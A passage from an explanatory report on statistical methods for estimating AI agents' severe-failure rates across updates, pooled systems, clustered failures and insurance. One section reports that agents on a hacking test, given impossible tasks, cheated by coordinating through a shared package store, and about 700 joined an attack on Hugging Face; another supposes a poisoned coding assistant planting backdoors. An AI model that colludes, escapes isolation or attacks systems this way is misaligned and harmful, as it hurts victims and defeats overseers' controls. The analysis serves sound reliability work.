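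In the simplest case, the operator knows that any change in the rate happened at the release. Suppose it considers it equally likely that the rate stayed the same and that the new version has an unrelated rate drawn from the first prior. The chance of 4 million clean sessions is (20/24)³, or 0.58, in the first case and 2/6, or 0.33, in the second, so observing them raises the probability of no change from 50 to 63 per cent. The new estimate is a mixture of full carry-over, weighted at 63 per cent, and reset, weighted at 37 per cent, with a mean of 0.14 and an upper limit of 0.35.

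The change-point mixture uses the old record while the new one agrees with it and largely drops it when they conflict, which a power prior can't do because its weight is fixed. If the new version had failed three times in its first 4 million sessions, the probability of no change would have fallen to 21 per cent and the mean would have risen to 0.58, compared with only 0.25 under full carry-over.

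When the date of a change in the failure rate is unknown, the model must include every possible date, and detecting the change takes many more failures. The record of 20 failures in 180 million sessions has 2 in the first half and 18 in the second. If the rate in each half has the prior Gamma(1, 2), this record is about 190 times as probable under a change at the midpoint as under a constant rate. An operator who had given such a change only a 10 per cent chance would now be 95 per cent sure of it. The evidence would be somewhat weaker if the date were unknown, because a model with many possible dates can also fit chance patterns. A dated log of changes would reduce the possible dates to a few.

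### How slowly a worse version shows itself

None of these methods can detect a higher failure rate until failures occur. If the update tripled the agent's rate from 0.15 to 0.45 per million sessions, the expected number of failures in the first 4 million sessions would be 1.8. The probability of seeing none, as in the example, would be e^(−1.8), or about 0.17.

The clean start is still some evidence that the rate has not tripled, because it is 3.3 times as probable at the old rate as at the tripled one. An operator who gave a tripling a 20 per cent chance, and otherwise expected no change, should lower that chance to 7 per cent.

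Suppose the operator wants an alarm that goes off when the new version is worse, with only about a 2 per cent chance of going off if it is no worse. The threshold has to be three failures over 4 million sessions and seven over 18 million.

| Rate of the new version (per million) | Chance of an alarm within 4 million sessions | Chance of an alarm within 18 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (unchanged) | 2% | 2% |
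| 0.30 (doubled) | 12% | 30% |
| 0.45 (tripled) | 27% | 70% |
| 1.5 (ten times higher) | 94% | Over 99% |

A doubling would probably escape notice for as long as the old version was in service. Only a disastrous update shows up quickly.

The weight given to the old record also affects how quickly the estimate responds to a change in the failure rate. If the rate has tripled and failures arrive at exactly the new rate, the estimate under full carry-over takes 20 million sessions to climb from 0.15 to 0.30, halfway to the true value. Discounting the old record to a quarter shortens this to 5 million sessions, and the power prior shortens it to 3 million. The drawback of discounting is that it can make a version with no failures so far look too safe.

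A staged release, in which the operator gives the new version to a few customers first, limits the number of further failures while reports are still on their way. It doesn't reduce the number of failures needed to detect a problem. An alarm that needs three severe failures still needs three, whether they take a week or two months. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar proposal for self-driving cars by Peter Bishop and colleagues. It ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of getting through a limited period without failure, and the estimate improves as safe operation accumulates.

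### "No worse than the existing system"

Developers usually describe an update as an improvement rather than a random change, and regulators in several industries accept similar arguments. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) mention two examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified procedure for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires that changes to a railway leave it at least as safe as before. The paper examines what numerical conclusions such a belief justifies.

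It considers software that acts only on demand and measures its reliability by the probability of failure on a random demand. The assessor has confidence c that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. It again uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

Confidence that a new system improves on the old one gives little assurance without tests of the new system. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails on one demand in a thousand and is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability is then about 0.10, since in the remaining 10 per cent of cases the new system might fail every time. Tests quickly rule out such extreme possibilities. In a similar case, where the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that the old system's failure probability is at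 most 0.001, a thousand demands without a failure reduce the worst case to 0.00104. But no number of failure-free demands can take it below 0.001, because the assessor has stated no confidence that either system is better than that.

To get below this floor, the assessor has to say how good the old system might be, for example with a full probability distribution. If the new system is certainly no worse than the old one, using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one seems like a convenient and cautious shortcut.

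Littlewood and colleagues show that it isn't cautious. Their example gives the old system's failure probability a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, which has a mean of about 0.001.

| Clean demands on the new system | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case if certainly no worse | Worst case if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 | 0.00065 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 | 0.000237 |
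| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 | 0.000114 |

Even though the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, the true expected failure probability could be two-thirds higher than the shortcut's estimate after 10,000 demands without a failure, and three times the estimate after 100,000.

A case with two possible rates explains this apparent paradox. Suppose an old agent's rate was either 0.02 or 1.0 per million sessions, with equal probability. If the new agent had the same rate as the old, 10 million clean sessions would all but rule out the rate of 1.0, and the expected rate would fall to 0.020. Now suppose the update left a rate of 0.02 unchanged but reduced a rate of 1.0 to 0.1. The new agent is then at least as safe in either case. But an agent with a rate of 0.1 has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10 million sessions without a failure, so the clean record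 no longer rules out the bad case, and the expected rate is 0.045. The worst-case prior assumes improvements only where they make a bad agent harder to recognise in this way.

For the invented agent, the error from the shortcut is small, because the new record is short. If the operator is certain of improvement, the same method adapted to failure rates gives a worst-case mean of 0.125 after 4 million clean sessions, indistinguishable from full carry-over. After 18 million it is 0.084, where full carry-over gives 0.079. Doubt about the improvement matters far more. After the 4 million clean sessions, the worst-case mean is

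- 0.125 if the operator is certain that the new version is no worse
- 0.15 if it is 90 per cent sure
- 0.27 if it is 50 per cent sure

At 90 per cent confidence, the clean start has only brought the estimate back to its value for the old version. At 50 per cent, the worst case is well above the reset's 0.167, so even a reset is not the most cautious option.

### Grounds for believing in an improvement

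The confidence c therefore needs evidence of its own, and Salako and colleagues list several kinds. The strongest case is a new safety monitor that can only block actions. Anything that makes the combined system fail would also have made the old one fail, so the failure rate should not rise unless the monitor itself causes failures. Fixing a known defect is weaker evidence, since some fixes introduce new bugs. A better development process is weaker still, because it supports a claim about systems in general and this one could be an exception. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value for c, reasoning that programmers make things better more often than worse.

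An AI operator could apply the same ranking. A permission check on payments resembles the added monitor and might justify confidence above 90 per cent, at least for failures that involve payments. A new model resembles the better development process. Since GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.2 in most categories, 90 per cent would be hard to defend for a new model without testing it. The operator could also use these differences to set the weight in a power prior, keeping most of the old record after adding a permission check and little of it after changing the model.

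Salako and colleagues also found that an excellent old record can increase the amount of failure-free operation a new system needs. In their example, a self-driving car moves to a new city and must be shown, with 95 per cent confidence, to be no more deadly than human drivers. Their formulas apply equally to a new version in the same city. The assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the car's death rate in each city is at most a hundredth of the human rate, and 95 per cent sure that the car is no more deadly in the new city than in the old one. Under one of their formulas, a car with no earlier record needs 81 million miles without a death in the new city. With 460 million death-free miles in the old city, it needs only 17 million, but with 10 billion it needs about 112 million.

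A very long clean record shows that the car was almost perfect in the old city, far better than the goal. The assessor's stated beliefs then allow all of the 5 per cent doubt to fall on one possibility, that the car is nearly perfect in the old city and worse than human drivers in the new one. Few people would believe that a better record makes the car more dangerous in the new city, so the result is best read as a sign that the assessor has left something out, such as a limit on how much worse a near-perfect system could become.

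### Old evidence at a reduced rate

An assessor who accepts these worst-case rules can calculate how much old evidence is equivalent to a given amount of new evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, do this for a self-driving car that stays in one city while the season changes from winter to summer. Difficult situations, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14 per cent of driving in winter and 9 per cent in summer. On that basis they assume 90 per cent confidence that the car is no worse in summer. They also assume 80 per cent confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios. They want to show that its failure probability in summer is at most one in 1,000.

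After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent. In this example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old conditions can replace about 120 in the new ones, so each old scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a new one. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds no confidence, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is no worse than winter, which winter driving alone can't test.

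The ratio of an eighth follows from the two stated confidence levels and the chosen target, and would change with any of them, so an AI operator could not simply reuse it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also hold the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. A change of season measurably affects how often the car meets difficult conditions, which gives the assessor some basis for the 90 per cent. An operator who replaces an agent's model has no comparable measurement until the new version has been tested or used.

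## Pooling systems, and failures with a common cause

An operator with a short record can use evidence from other systems as well as from earlier versions. Suppose an auditor collects the records of three office agents from different developers, which have had 0, 1 and 5 severe failures in 10 million sessions each. The raw rates are 0, 0.1 and 0.5 per million sessions, but the first agent can surely fail, and the third may have been unlucky. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate a prior from the group and then update it with each system's own record, as the Toronto researchers did with their forty car trips.

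These methods assume that the agents are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the counts, the auditor has no reason to expect one agent to be safer than another and would make the same predictions if someone shuffled their names. The agents' true rates then behave like random draws from one population, which the prior describes.

### A prior from three agents

The raw rates vary more than the true rates because chance adds variance. The auditor therefore calculates the variance of the raw rates and subtracts the part expected from chance, which for Poisson counts is the mean rate divided by the exposure.

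- Mean of the raw rates: 0.2
- Variance of the raw rates: (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.07
- Variance due to chance: 0.2/10 = 0.02
- Variance between the true rates: 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05

A Gamma distribution with this mean and variance has β = 0.2/0.05 = 4 and α = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Statisticians call this *moment matching*. The usual two additions then give each agent's estimate.

| Severe failures | Raw rate (per million sessions) | Posterior | Estimate (per million sessions) |
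|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Gamma(0.8, 14) | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.10 | Gamma(1.8, 14) | 0.129 |
| 5 | 0.50 | Gamma(5.8, 14) | 0.414 |

Each estimate lies 29 per cent of the way from the agent's raw rate to the group's mean. A fourth agent with no record would start from a Gamma(0.8, 4) prior. This prior has a better basis than the invented agent's first prior, which was a guess, but it still rests on only six failures.

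If the three agents had 1, 2 and 3 failures instead, the mean would still be 0.2, but the variance of the raw rates would be only 0.01. Subtracting the 0.02 due to chance leaves −0.01. Since a variance can't be negative, analysts usually replace it with zero. This makes β infinite, and every agent gets an estimate of 0.2 regardless of its own record. Such *complete pooling* would be right if the agents had identical rates, but three agents are too few to show that. Even if true rates varied as Gamma(0.8, 4) describes, the estimated variance from three agents with 10 million sessions each would be zero or negative more than a third of the time.

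Moment matching also uses each agent's failures twice, once in the prior and again in the update. The auditor can avoid this by leaving an agent out when estimating its prior, though here that leaves only two agents to estimate from. For the agent with no failures, the other two give Gamma(1.8, 6), and its estimate doubles to 0.11. For the agent with five failures, the other two give a mean of 0.05 and no variance, so complete pooling assigns it a rate of 0.05. At that rate, the chance of five or more failures in 10 million sessions is only about 1 in 5,800. The Idaho National Laboratory's industry-average figures for nuclear plants come with a warning that applies here: analysts should check that the prior and the plant's own data are consistent before combining them.

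An operator can apply the same calculation to types of use within one agent's record. Splitting the invented agent's 18 million sessions into ten equal types, with a separate prior for each, gave misleading results. If two failures occur in different types, moment matching pools the types completely and estimates 0.11 failures per million sessions for each. If both occur in the same type, the estimate is 0.61 for that type and 0.056 for each of the others. The average across types equals the observed 0.11 in both cases.

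### Two-stage models of nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the rates of rare failures at a limited number of similar plants. *Bayesian Analysis of Piping Leak Frequency Using OECD/NEA Data* describes the usual procedure for estimating how often pipes leak. Analysts derive a general distribution of leak rates from a group of similar American plants, then update it for each plant using that plant's own record.

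Empirical Bayes treats the estimated α and β as exact. A *hierarchical* or *two-stage* model instead gives α and β a probability distribution, the *hyperprior*, and averages over their plausible values.

In a simplified example, the auditor considers only two populations and initially gives them equal probability. In one, every agent has a rate of 0.2, and in the other, rates vary as Gamma(0.8, 4). The counts 0, 1 and 5 are 2.4 times as probable if the rates vary, which raises the probability of varying rates to 71 per cent. The counts 1, 2 and 3 are 5.2 times as probable if the rates are identical, which lowers the probability of varying rates to 16 per cent.

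| Failures of the three agents | Empirical Bayes estimates | Averaged over both populations |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 | 0.057, 0.129, 0.414 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 |

The averaged estimates are less extreme in both cases. Six failures are too few to tell whether the agents differ, and the empirical Bayes estimates don't reflect that uncertainty.

Empirical Bayes and the hierarchical model can agree when there are more sources. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, compared them on 23 sources of data about nuclear plants losing their outside power supply, with 29 events in about 332 years. Empirical Bayes gave Gamma(2.1, 23), with exposure in years. Its mean is 0.09 a year, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 0.2. The hierarchical model gave the same figures. Hierarchical models usually give wider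 intervals than empirical Bayes, because they include the uncertainty about α and β.

A hierarchical model still needs data from many members of the population, and running each member for longer is no substitute. In *Two-stage Bayesian models*, Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003) reviewed the method behind ZEDB, a German database of failures at nuclear facilities. They point out that with about ten plants, the hyperprior will keep influencing the result however long the plants operate. Similarly, billions of sessions with four agents would give precise estimates of those four agents' failure rates, but still only four draws from the population.

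Many combinations of the Gamma prior's α and β fit the data about equally well, so the analyst has to decide where to cut off the range. Bunea and colleagues cite an earlier review in which different cut-offs changed the median and the 95th percentile by up to a factor of five. In one test, on three plants with one failure in total, the 5th percentiles from their own program and ZEDB's differed by more than a factor of three, while the 95th percentiles were within about 11 per cent of each other.

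Simpler methods also have problems. Bunea and colleagues call a moment-fitting method by Vaurio elegant, but it doesn't work if no plant has had a failure or if there are only two plants, and it can give too optimistic an estimate for a plant with a low observed rate among plants with high ones. Ewing and Kunz (2017) report in *Fitting of failure rate data to gamma-Poisson distribution utilizing method of moments* that the empirical Bayes algorithms then in use gave inconsistent results.

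The shape of the prior matters most when the pooled systems differ greatly. In Kelly and Atwood's other example, the failure rates of digital control equipment ranged over orders of magnitude. With a Gamma prior, the population's mean rate was 0.09. With a lognormal prior and a broad hyperprior, it was 1.1, which is twelve times as high and above that distribution's 95th percentile. The medians were much closer, at 0.011 and 0.007, and so were the 95th percentiles, at 0.43 and 0.55. An auditor pooling very different AI systems should therefore probably report a median and an upper percentile, and be wary of the mean.

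### Why AI systems are hard to pool

Two-stage models assume that once the analyst knows how failure rates are distributed across the population of plants, one plant's failures provide no further information about another's rate. This assumption is doubtful for AI systems for several reasons.

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so an auditor may have only a handful of independent draws. Successive versions of a model add few more, and they are not exchangeable because their order matters. The auditor would expect the latest version to resemble its predecessor more than the first in the series, so shuffling the names would change the auditor's predictions.

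Many products also run on the same model. Suppose there are 30 products, ten on each of three models, and the failure rates of products on the same model have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the average rate, they are worth

30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 5.5

independent products. An auditor who counted 30 would have far too much confidence in the prior. But such products still differ in their tools and safeguards, so the auditor can't treat them as one system either. A hierarchical model can have separate levels for products and models, but the upper level would still contain only three members.

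Even systems from different developers may not fail independently. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, based on 50 interviews with insurance executives and outside specialists. The study distinguishes *concentration*, where many companies rely on one provider, from *correlation*, where apparently separate systems share data, design or patterns of behaviour and fail in similar ways. Correlation is harder to detect because there may be no common supplier or single outage to reveal it.

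An update to a shared model can also change the baseline failure rate of every product built on it at once, whereas drivers don't all become twice as dangerous on the same day. Suppose an earlier group of very similar products gave the prior Gamma(20, 100), with a mean of 0.2 failures per million sessions, and an update then doubles every product's rate to 0.4. A product with 4 failures in its next 10 million sessions would get an estimate of 24/110, or about 0.22, just over half its true rate. The more alike the products were before the update, the narrower the prior and the more it lowers the estimate.

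The group's total can also reveal such a change much sooner than one product's count. One product would go from about two failures in 10 million sessions to about four, which could easily be chance, while thirty products together would go from about 60 to about 120, which would be much harder to explain by chance. An auditor should therefore monitor the group's total separately from the individual estimates, and let the baseline change after an update.

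### Failures that arrive together

A shared model or tool can also make failures happen at the same time, as when one faulty change causes forty.

A *compound Poisson* model allows for this by separating causes from failures. The number of causes N follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and each cause produces a random number of failures M. If there are k causes, the total number of failures has mean k × E[M] and variance k × Var(M), where E[ ] means the expected value. The overall variance is the average of that variance plus the variance of that mean:

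Var(total) = μ × Var(M) + μ × E[M]² = μ × E[M²]

The expected total is μ × E[M], so the ratio of variance to mean is E[M²]/E[M], compared with 1 for a Poisson count. If every cause produces exactly m failures, the ratio is m. With clusters of forty, the variance is therefore forty times that of a Poisson count with the same mean, and the standard deviation is about six times as large.

When some causes produce many more failures than others, the rare large clusters account for most of the variance in the total number of failures. Suppose that 99 of every 100 causes produce one failure each and the other produces 700. The average is about 8 failures per cause, but if the number of causes follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the total is about 613 times its mean.

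Clusters can also grow by contagion, for example if one compromised agent sends malicious instructions to others. Suppose each failure sets off a Poisson-distributed number of further failures, with mean r below 1. The average cluster then contains 1/(1 − r) failures, and the ratio of variance to mean for the total failure count is 1/(1 − r)². With r = 0.9, clusters average ten failures but the ratio is 100, because a few clusters grow very large.

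The ordinary update does not account for failures that share a cause. For the agent with 20 severe failures in 180 million sessions, it gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.17 failures per million. If those failures came from only four causes, with five failures each, the same prior applied to causes gives Gamma(5, 182). Multiplying by five failures per cause gives an interval of 0.045 to 0.28 failures per million. The upper end is now about six times the lower end, compared with about 2.4 times before.

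Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose an agent averages 0.3 failures per million sessions. If failures occur one at a time, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 10 million sessions without a failure. If they occur in clusters of ten, the expected number of clusters in those sessions is only 0.3, and the chance of a clean record is 74 per cent.

### One attack or 700

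The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on what the analyst counts, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

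OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given those tasks looked for a way to cheat. They found that the shared store they installed software packages from also let them notice each other's activity. One agent used the store to set up a message board. About 1,200 agents took part in it, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

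An analyst who counted each attacking agent as a failure would record 700 failures. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, that is a rate of 3.5 per cent, and treating the agents as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3.3 to 3.8 per cent. It also implies that another 20,000 agents would produce about 700 attackers, give or take a few dozen. That is hard to believe, because there might be none without a shared store and thousands with one.

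Counting one attack in one batch of agents gives a much less precise estimate. With a flat prior, the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 0.24 to 5.6 attacks per batch. This interval is nearly useless for prediction, but its width reflects how little evidence one batch provides about the next.

The attack is better counted as one severe failure than as 700, because one company suffered one attack, which lasted several days. The figure of 700 measures the attack's size and would be more relevant to a different question, such as how readily agents join an attack when other agents invite them. Even then, the 700 agents read the same messages, so they did not make 700 independent decisions.

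### Counting by cause

An operator can apply the same idea to its own records. It uses a Poisson-Gamma update to estimate the rate of causes, and separately records how many failures each cause produces. The expected failure rate is the rate of causes multiplied by the average number of failures per cause.

Suppose the invented agent's two failures came from the same faulty tool. If we count causes instead of failures, there is one event, and the prior Gamma(1, 2) updates to Gamma(2, 20), with a mean of 0.10 causes per million sessions. If every cause produces two failures, the mean failure rate is 0.20 per million sessions, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.024 to 0.56, which is wider than the original interval of 0.031 to 0.36. The mean rises from 0.15 to 0.20 because the prior's one imaginary event now counts as a cause that produced two failures.

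The average number of failures per cause is harder to estimate than this example suggests. If one cause in a hundred produces 700 failures and the rest produce one each, the true average is about 8. An operator that has seen ten causes will probably have seen only the small ones, and would estimate an average of 1. Running more sessions improves the estimate only once they include a cause that produces 700 failures.

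The operator also needs a rule for when two failures share a cause. One workable rule is to count failures as a single event if one specific repair would have prevented them all. Separating the agents' activity in the package store would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack counts as one event. But "a better model" might prevent every agent failure, so the operator must decide in advance which repairs are specific enough. Otherwise the operator could lower its count by merging separate causes. Publishing the number of failures beside the number of causes would let outsiders check for this.

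### Clean records from correlated tests

Clusters of successes can mislead an assessor too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study software that acts on demand and passes every test. Their model has two parameters: the probability x of failing on a random demand, and the probability c that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is

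(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − c)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When c equals x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. The table shows the chance that software that fails on one demand in 10,000 passes 100,000 tests.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing all 100,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.9999 |

In the last row, the software either always succeeds or always fails, so further tests add nothing to the first.

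Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who mostly believes that tests are independent but gives a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation and another 5 per cent to negative correlation. Under full independence, confidence that the software meets its target rises towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. In the worst case that the assessor's beliefs allow, confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The decline comes from the possibility of positive correlation, since that of negative correlation makes no noticeable difference.

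This seems perverse, but a simpler example makes sense of it. Suppose an assessor of an AI agent starts with three possibilities:

- a 60 per cent chance that the rate is 0.01 failures per million sessions
- a 35 per cent chance that the rate is 0.3
- a 5 per cent chance that the rate is 0.3 but the monitor is broken and will never record a failure

The probability that the agent is good rises from 60 to 89 per cent after 10 million clean sessions, because the record nearly rules out a bad agent with a working monitor. It then falls to 82 per cent after 100 million and 37 per cent after 300 million. Even a good agent should have had about three failures in 300 million sessions, so a clean record suggests that failures are not being counted. Salako and Zhao mention similar explanations, such as tests that are too easy or a checking procedure that misses failures.

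*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the analysis to records that contain failures. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than one with none, because in the paper's model a failure followed by a success rules out the extreme case in which failures never end. Even so, each extra failure greatly increases the amount of testing the assessor needs.

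The fall to zero depends on assuming the worst case. In Salako and Zhao's preliminary results, the two kinds of assessment agree much better if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. Their model leaves out software updates, so it can't represent an agent whose failures become more or less clustered with a new version.

### One AI assistant and 4,000 policies

Failures with a common cause can matter more to an insurer than all the independent failures together. The reinsurer Gen Re illustrates this with an invented portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies. Each has an annual premium of $15,000, for a total of $150 million, and covers losses up to $2 million. About 200 policyholders a year have an ordinary incident, such as a ransomware infection, at an average cost of $250,000, so the expected annual cost is $50 million.

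The Poisson model suits these claims well. With an average of 200 independent claims a year, the standard deviation of the yearly count is 14, or 7 per cent, and ten years of records would contain about 2,000 claims.

Now suppose that 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone poisons its underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. If an attacker used the backdoor against all 4,000, the insurer could owe up to $2 million for each, or $8 billion in total, which is more than fifty years of premiums.

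Gen Re argues that nobody can put a probability on this event, because nothing like it has happened at scale. A Bayesian can always get one from a prior, but here the data would hardly change it. Ten years of the portfolio provide 100,000 policy-years of evidence about ordinary incidents, but only ten years about an event that strikes the whole portfolio. With no such event in that time, a flat prior gives an upper limit of 0.3 events a year. An annual probability of 1.25 per cent would be enough to add $100 million to the expected cost and use up the rest of the premium. Showing that the rate is below that level would take 240 years without an event.

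Gen Re therefore recommends limiting the loss in the contract. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the backdoor costs the insurer no more than $400 million, or 267 per cent of annual premiums. Ordinary claims add 33 per cent, bringing the total to 300 per cent, which is about where many reinsurance contracts for cyber risk cap payments. If the insurer didn't know which policyholders shared a supplier, it could still calculate a limit of $1 billion by assuming that all 10,000 policies paid $100,000.

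This calculation doesn't need a failure rate, but it needs a rule for what counts as one event. Gen Re describes template policy wording that defines a widespread event as one that affects at least five outside computer systems, though each insurer can change that number. All losses from such an event fall under one limit, however many claims they produce, so the insurer is counting by cause, using a definition fixed before the event.

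The limit protects the insurer by leaving any loss above it with the customers. A policyholder with $2 million of damage would receive $100,000, and across 4,000 policies the uninsured loss could reach $7.6 billion.

### What insurers covered in late 2026

For years, most business insurance policies neither included nor excluded AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons writes that insurers are cautious partly because claims can cluster. For example, a badly calibrated AI inspection system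 can pass a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims.

More than 60 property and liability insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to Allen, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests by April. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions have also spread to professional liability policies. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover.

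Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly not excluded AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that companies such as QBE, Beazley and MSIG were instead clarifying how their policies apply to it. An agent can still cause a loss that such a policy might not cover, for example by misusing access that the customer deliberately gave it, with no unauthorised entry. Some in the industry were discussing narrower exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations.

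Specialist policies cover some of the gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance against risks such as a model performing badly or giving false information. Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Brokers, who arrange cover for businesses, disagree with the broadest exclusions but share the concern about failures with a common cause. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, said such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In November, Aon warned that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

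The Zurich study divides AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Existing insurance products can in principle cover limited, well-understood losses, which are also the ones that suit a Poisson-Gamma estimate. For the largest systemic losses, the study suggests that governments may have to share the cost, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters.

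Exclusions may also slow data collection. An insurer that doesn't cover AI losses has little reason to record them, so it may never have the claims data that could supply a prior for later policies.

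## Learning from lesser failures and pre-release tests

An operator with no severe failures on record and no claims history to draw on can still use evidence from the smaller mistakes its agent makes every day and from failures its testers provoke before release.

A *lesser failure* is a mistake that usually stays below the harm threshold but occasionally goes on to cross it, such as a dangerous command that a permission check nearly always blocks. If lesser failures occur at a rate μ (mu), and each has a probability q of becoming severe, then

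severe rate = μ × q

Suppose the new agent's 10 million clean sessions contained 1,000 lesser failures. That puts μ at 100 per million sessions, give or take about 3 per cent. None of the 1,000 became severe, so with a flat prior the 95 per cent upper limit on q is 0.3 per cent. The limit on the severe rate is then 100 × 0.003, or 0.30 per million. The flat prior gave the same limit from 10 million clean sessions when lesser failures were ignored. With 10,000 lesser failures, μ would be ten times higher and the limit on q ten times lower, so the limit on the severe rate would still be 0.30 per million.

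The likelihood explains why. If N lesser failures include n that became severe, the two outcomes form separate Poisson processes, with rates λ = μq for the severe ones and κ = μ(1 − q) for the rest. The likelihood is proportional to

λⁿ e^(−λE) × κ^(N−n) e^(−κE)

The failures that stayed minor appear only in the second part, which doesn't contain λ, so they give no information about the severe rate unless the operator knows something about q from another source.

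### Finding q

One source of evidence about q is the record of other agents. Suppose earlier agents had 20,000 lesser failures, of which four became severe. Adding the new agent's 1,000 lesser failures and starting from a flat prior gives q a distribution close to Gamma(5, 21,000), with an upper limit of 0.044 per cent. The limit on the new agent's severe rate falls to 0.044 per million, about a seventh of the limit from its own record alone. The new agent would take 200 million sessions to produce 20,000 lesser failures at its current pace, so the earlier record in effect substitutes for that much exposure.

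The borrowing assumes that the agents share q, but not that they share a severe failure rate. A shared q can be easier to defend because q often depends on the agents' surroundings, such as how quickly staff notice and reverse a wrong payment, and these may stay the same when the model changes. The operator can measure μ again for each version within days, since a million sessions produce roughly 100 lesser failures.

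Experiments are another source of evidence about q. If a dangerous command does harm only when the permission check fails, testers can send the check 10,000 staged commands. If it blocks them all, the upper limit on q is 0.03 per cent, and the limit on the severe rate is 0.03 per million. The staged commands have to resemble real ones, as in staged tests of a monitor. The Toronto drivers' index sets its severity layers by rarity, but rarity is no substitute for either source.

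### When the causes differ

A single value of q works only while the mix of lesser failures stays the same. Suppose nearly all of an agent's lesser failures are clumsy commands, which rarely do harm, and the rest are uses of a password it should not have. An update then halves the rate of clumsy commands and triples the rate of password misuse. All rates are per million sessions.

| Cause | q | Lesser failures, before | Severe failures, before | Lesser failures, after | Severe failures, after |
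|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy commands | 0.01% | 99 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Misused passwords | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 100 | 0.06 | 53 | 0.155 |

Lesser failures fall by almost half while severe ones more than double. An operator who kept the old overall q of 0.06 per cent would forecast 0.03 severe failures per million sessions, a fifth of the true rate. The example is invented, but GPT-6 Astra's total flags similarly fell while its flags for credential searches rose.

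Counting each cause separately would reveal the change, but the dangerous cause also has the fewest events. Some severe failures, such as a payment to a plausible but wrong account, may have no lesser form. For these failures, 10 million clean sessions still support only the original limit of 0.30, however well the operator knows q for the others.

### Repeating the dangerous step

In a test environment, a tester can restart an agent from the same lesser failure thousands of times and count how often it gets worse. The decomposition then does save work, because the tester no longer has to wait for the first step before observing the second. *Multilevel splitting* extends this to many steps:

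P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × …

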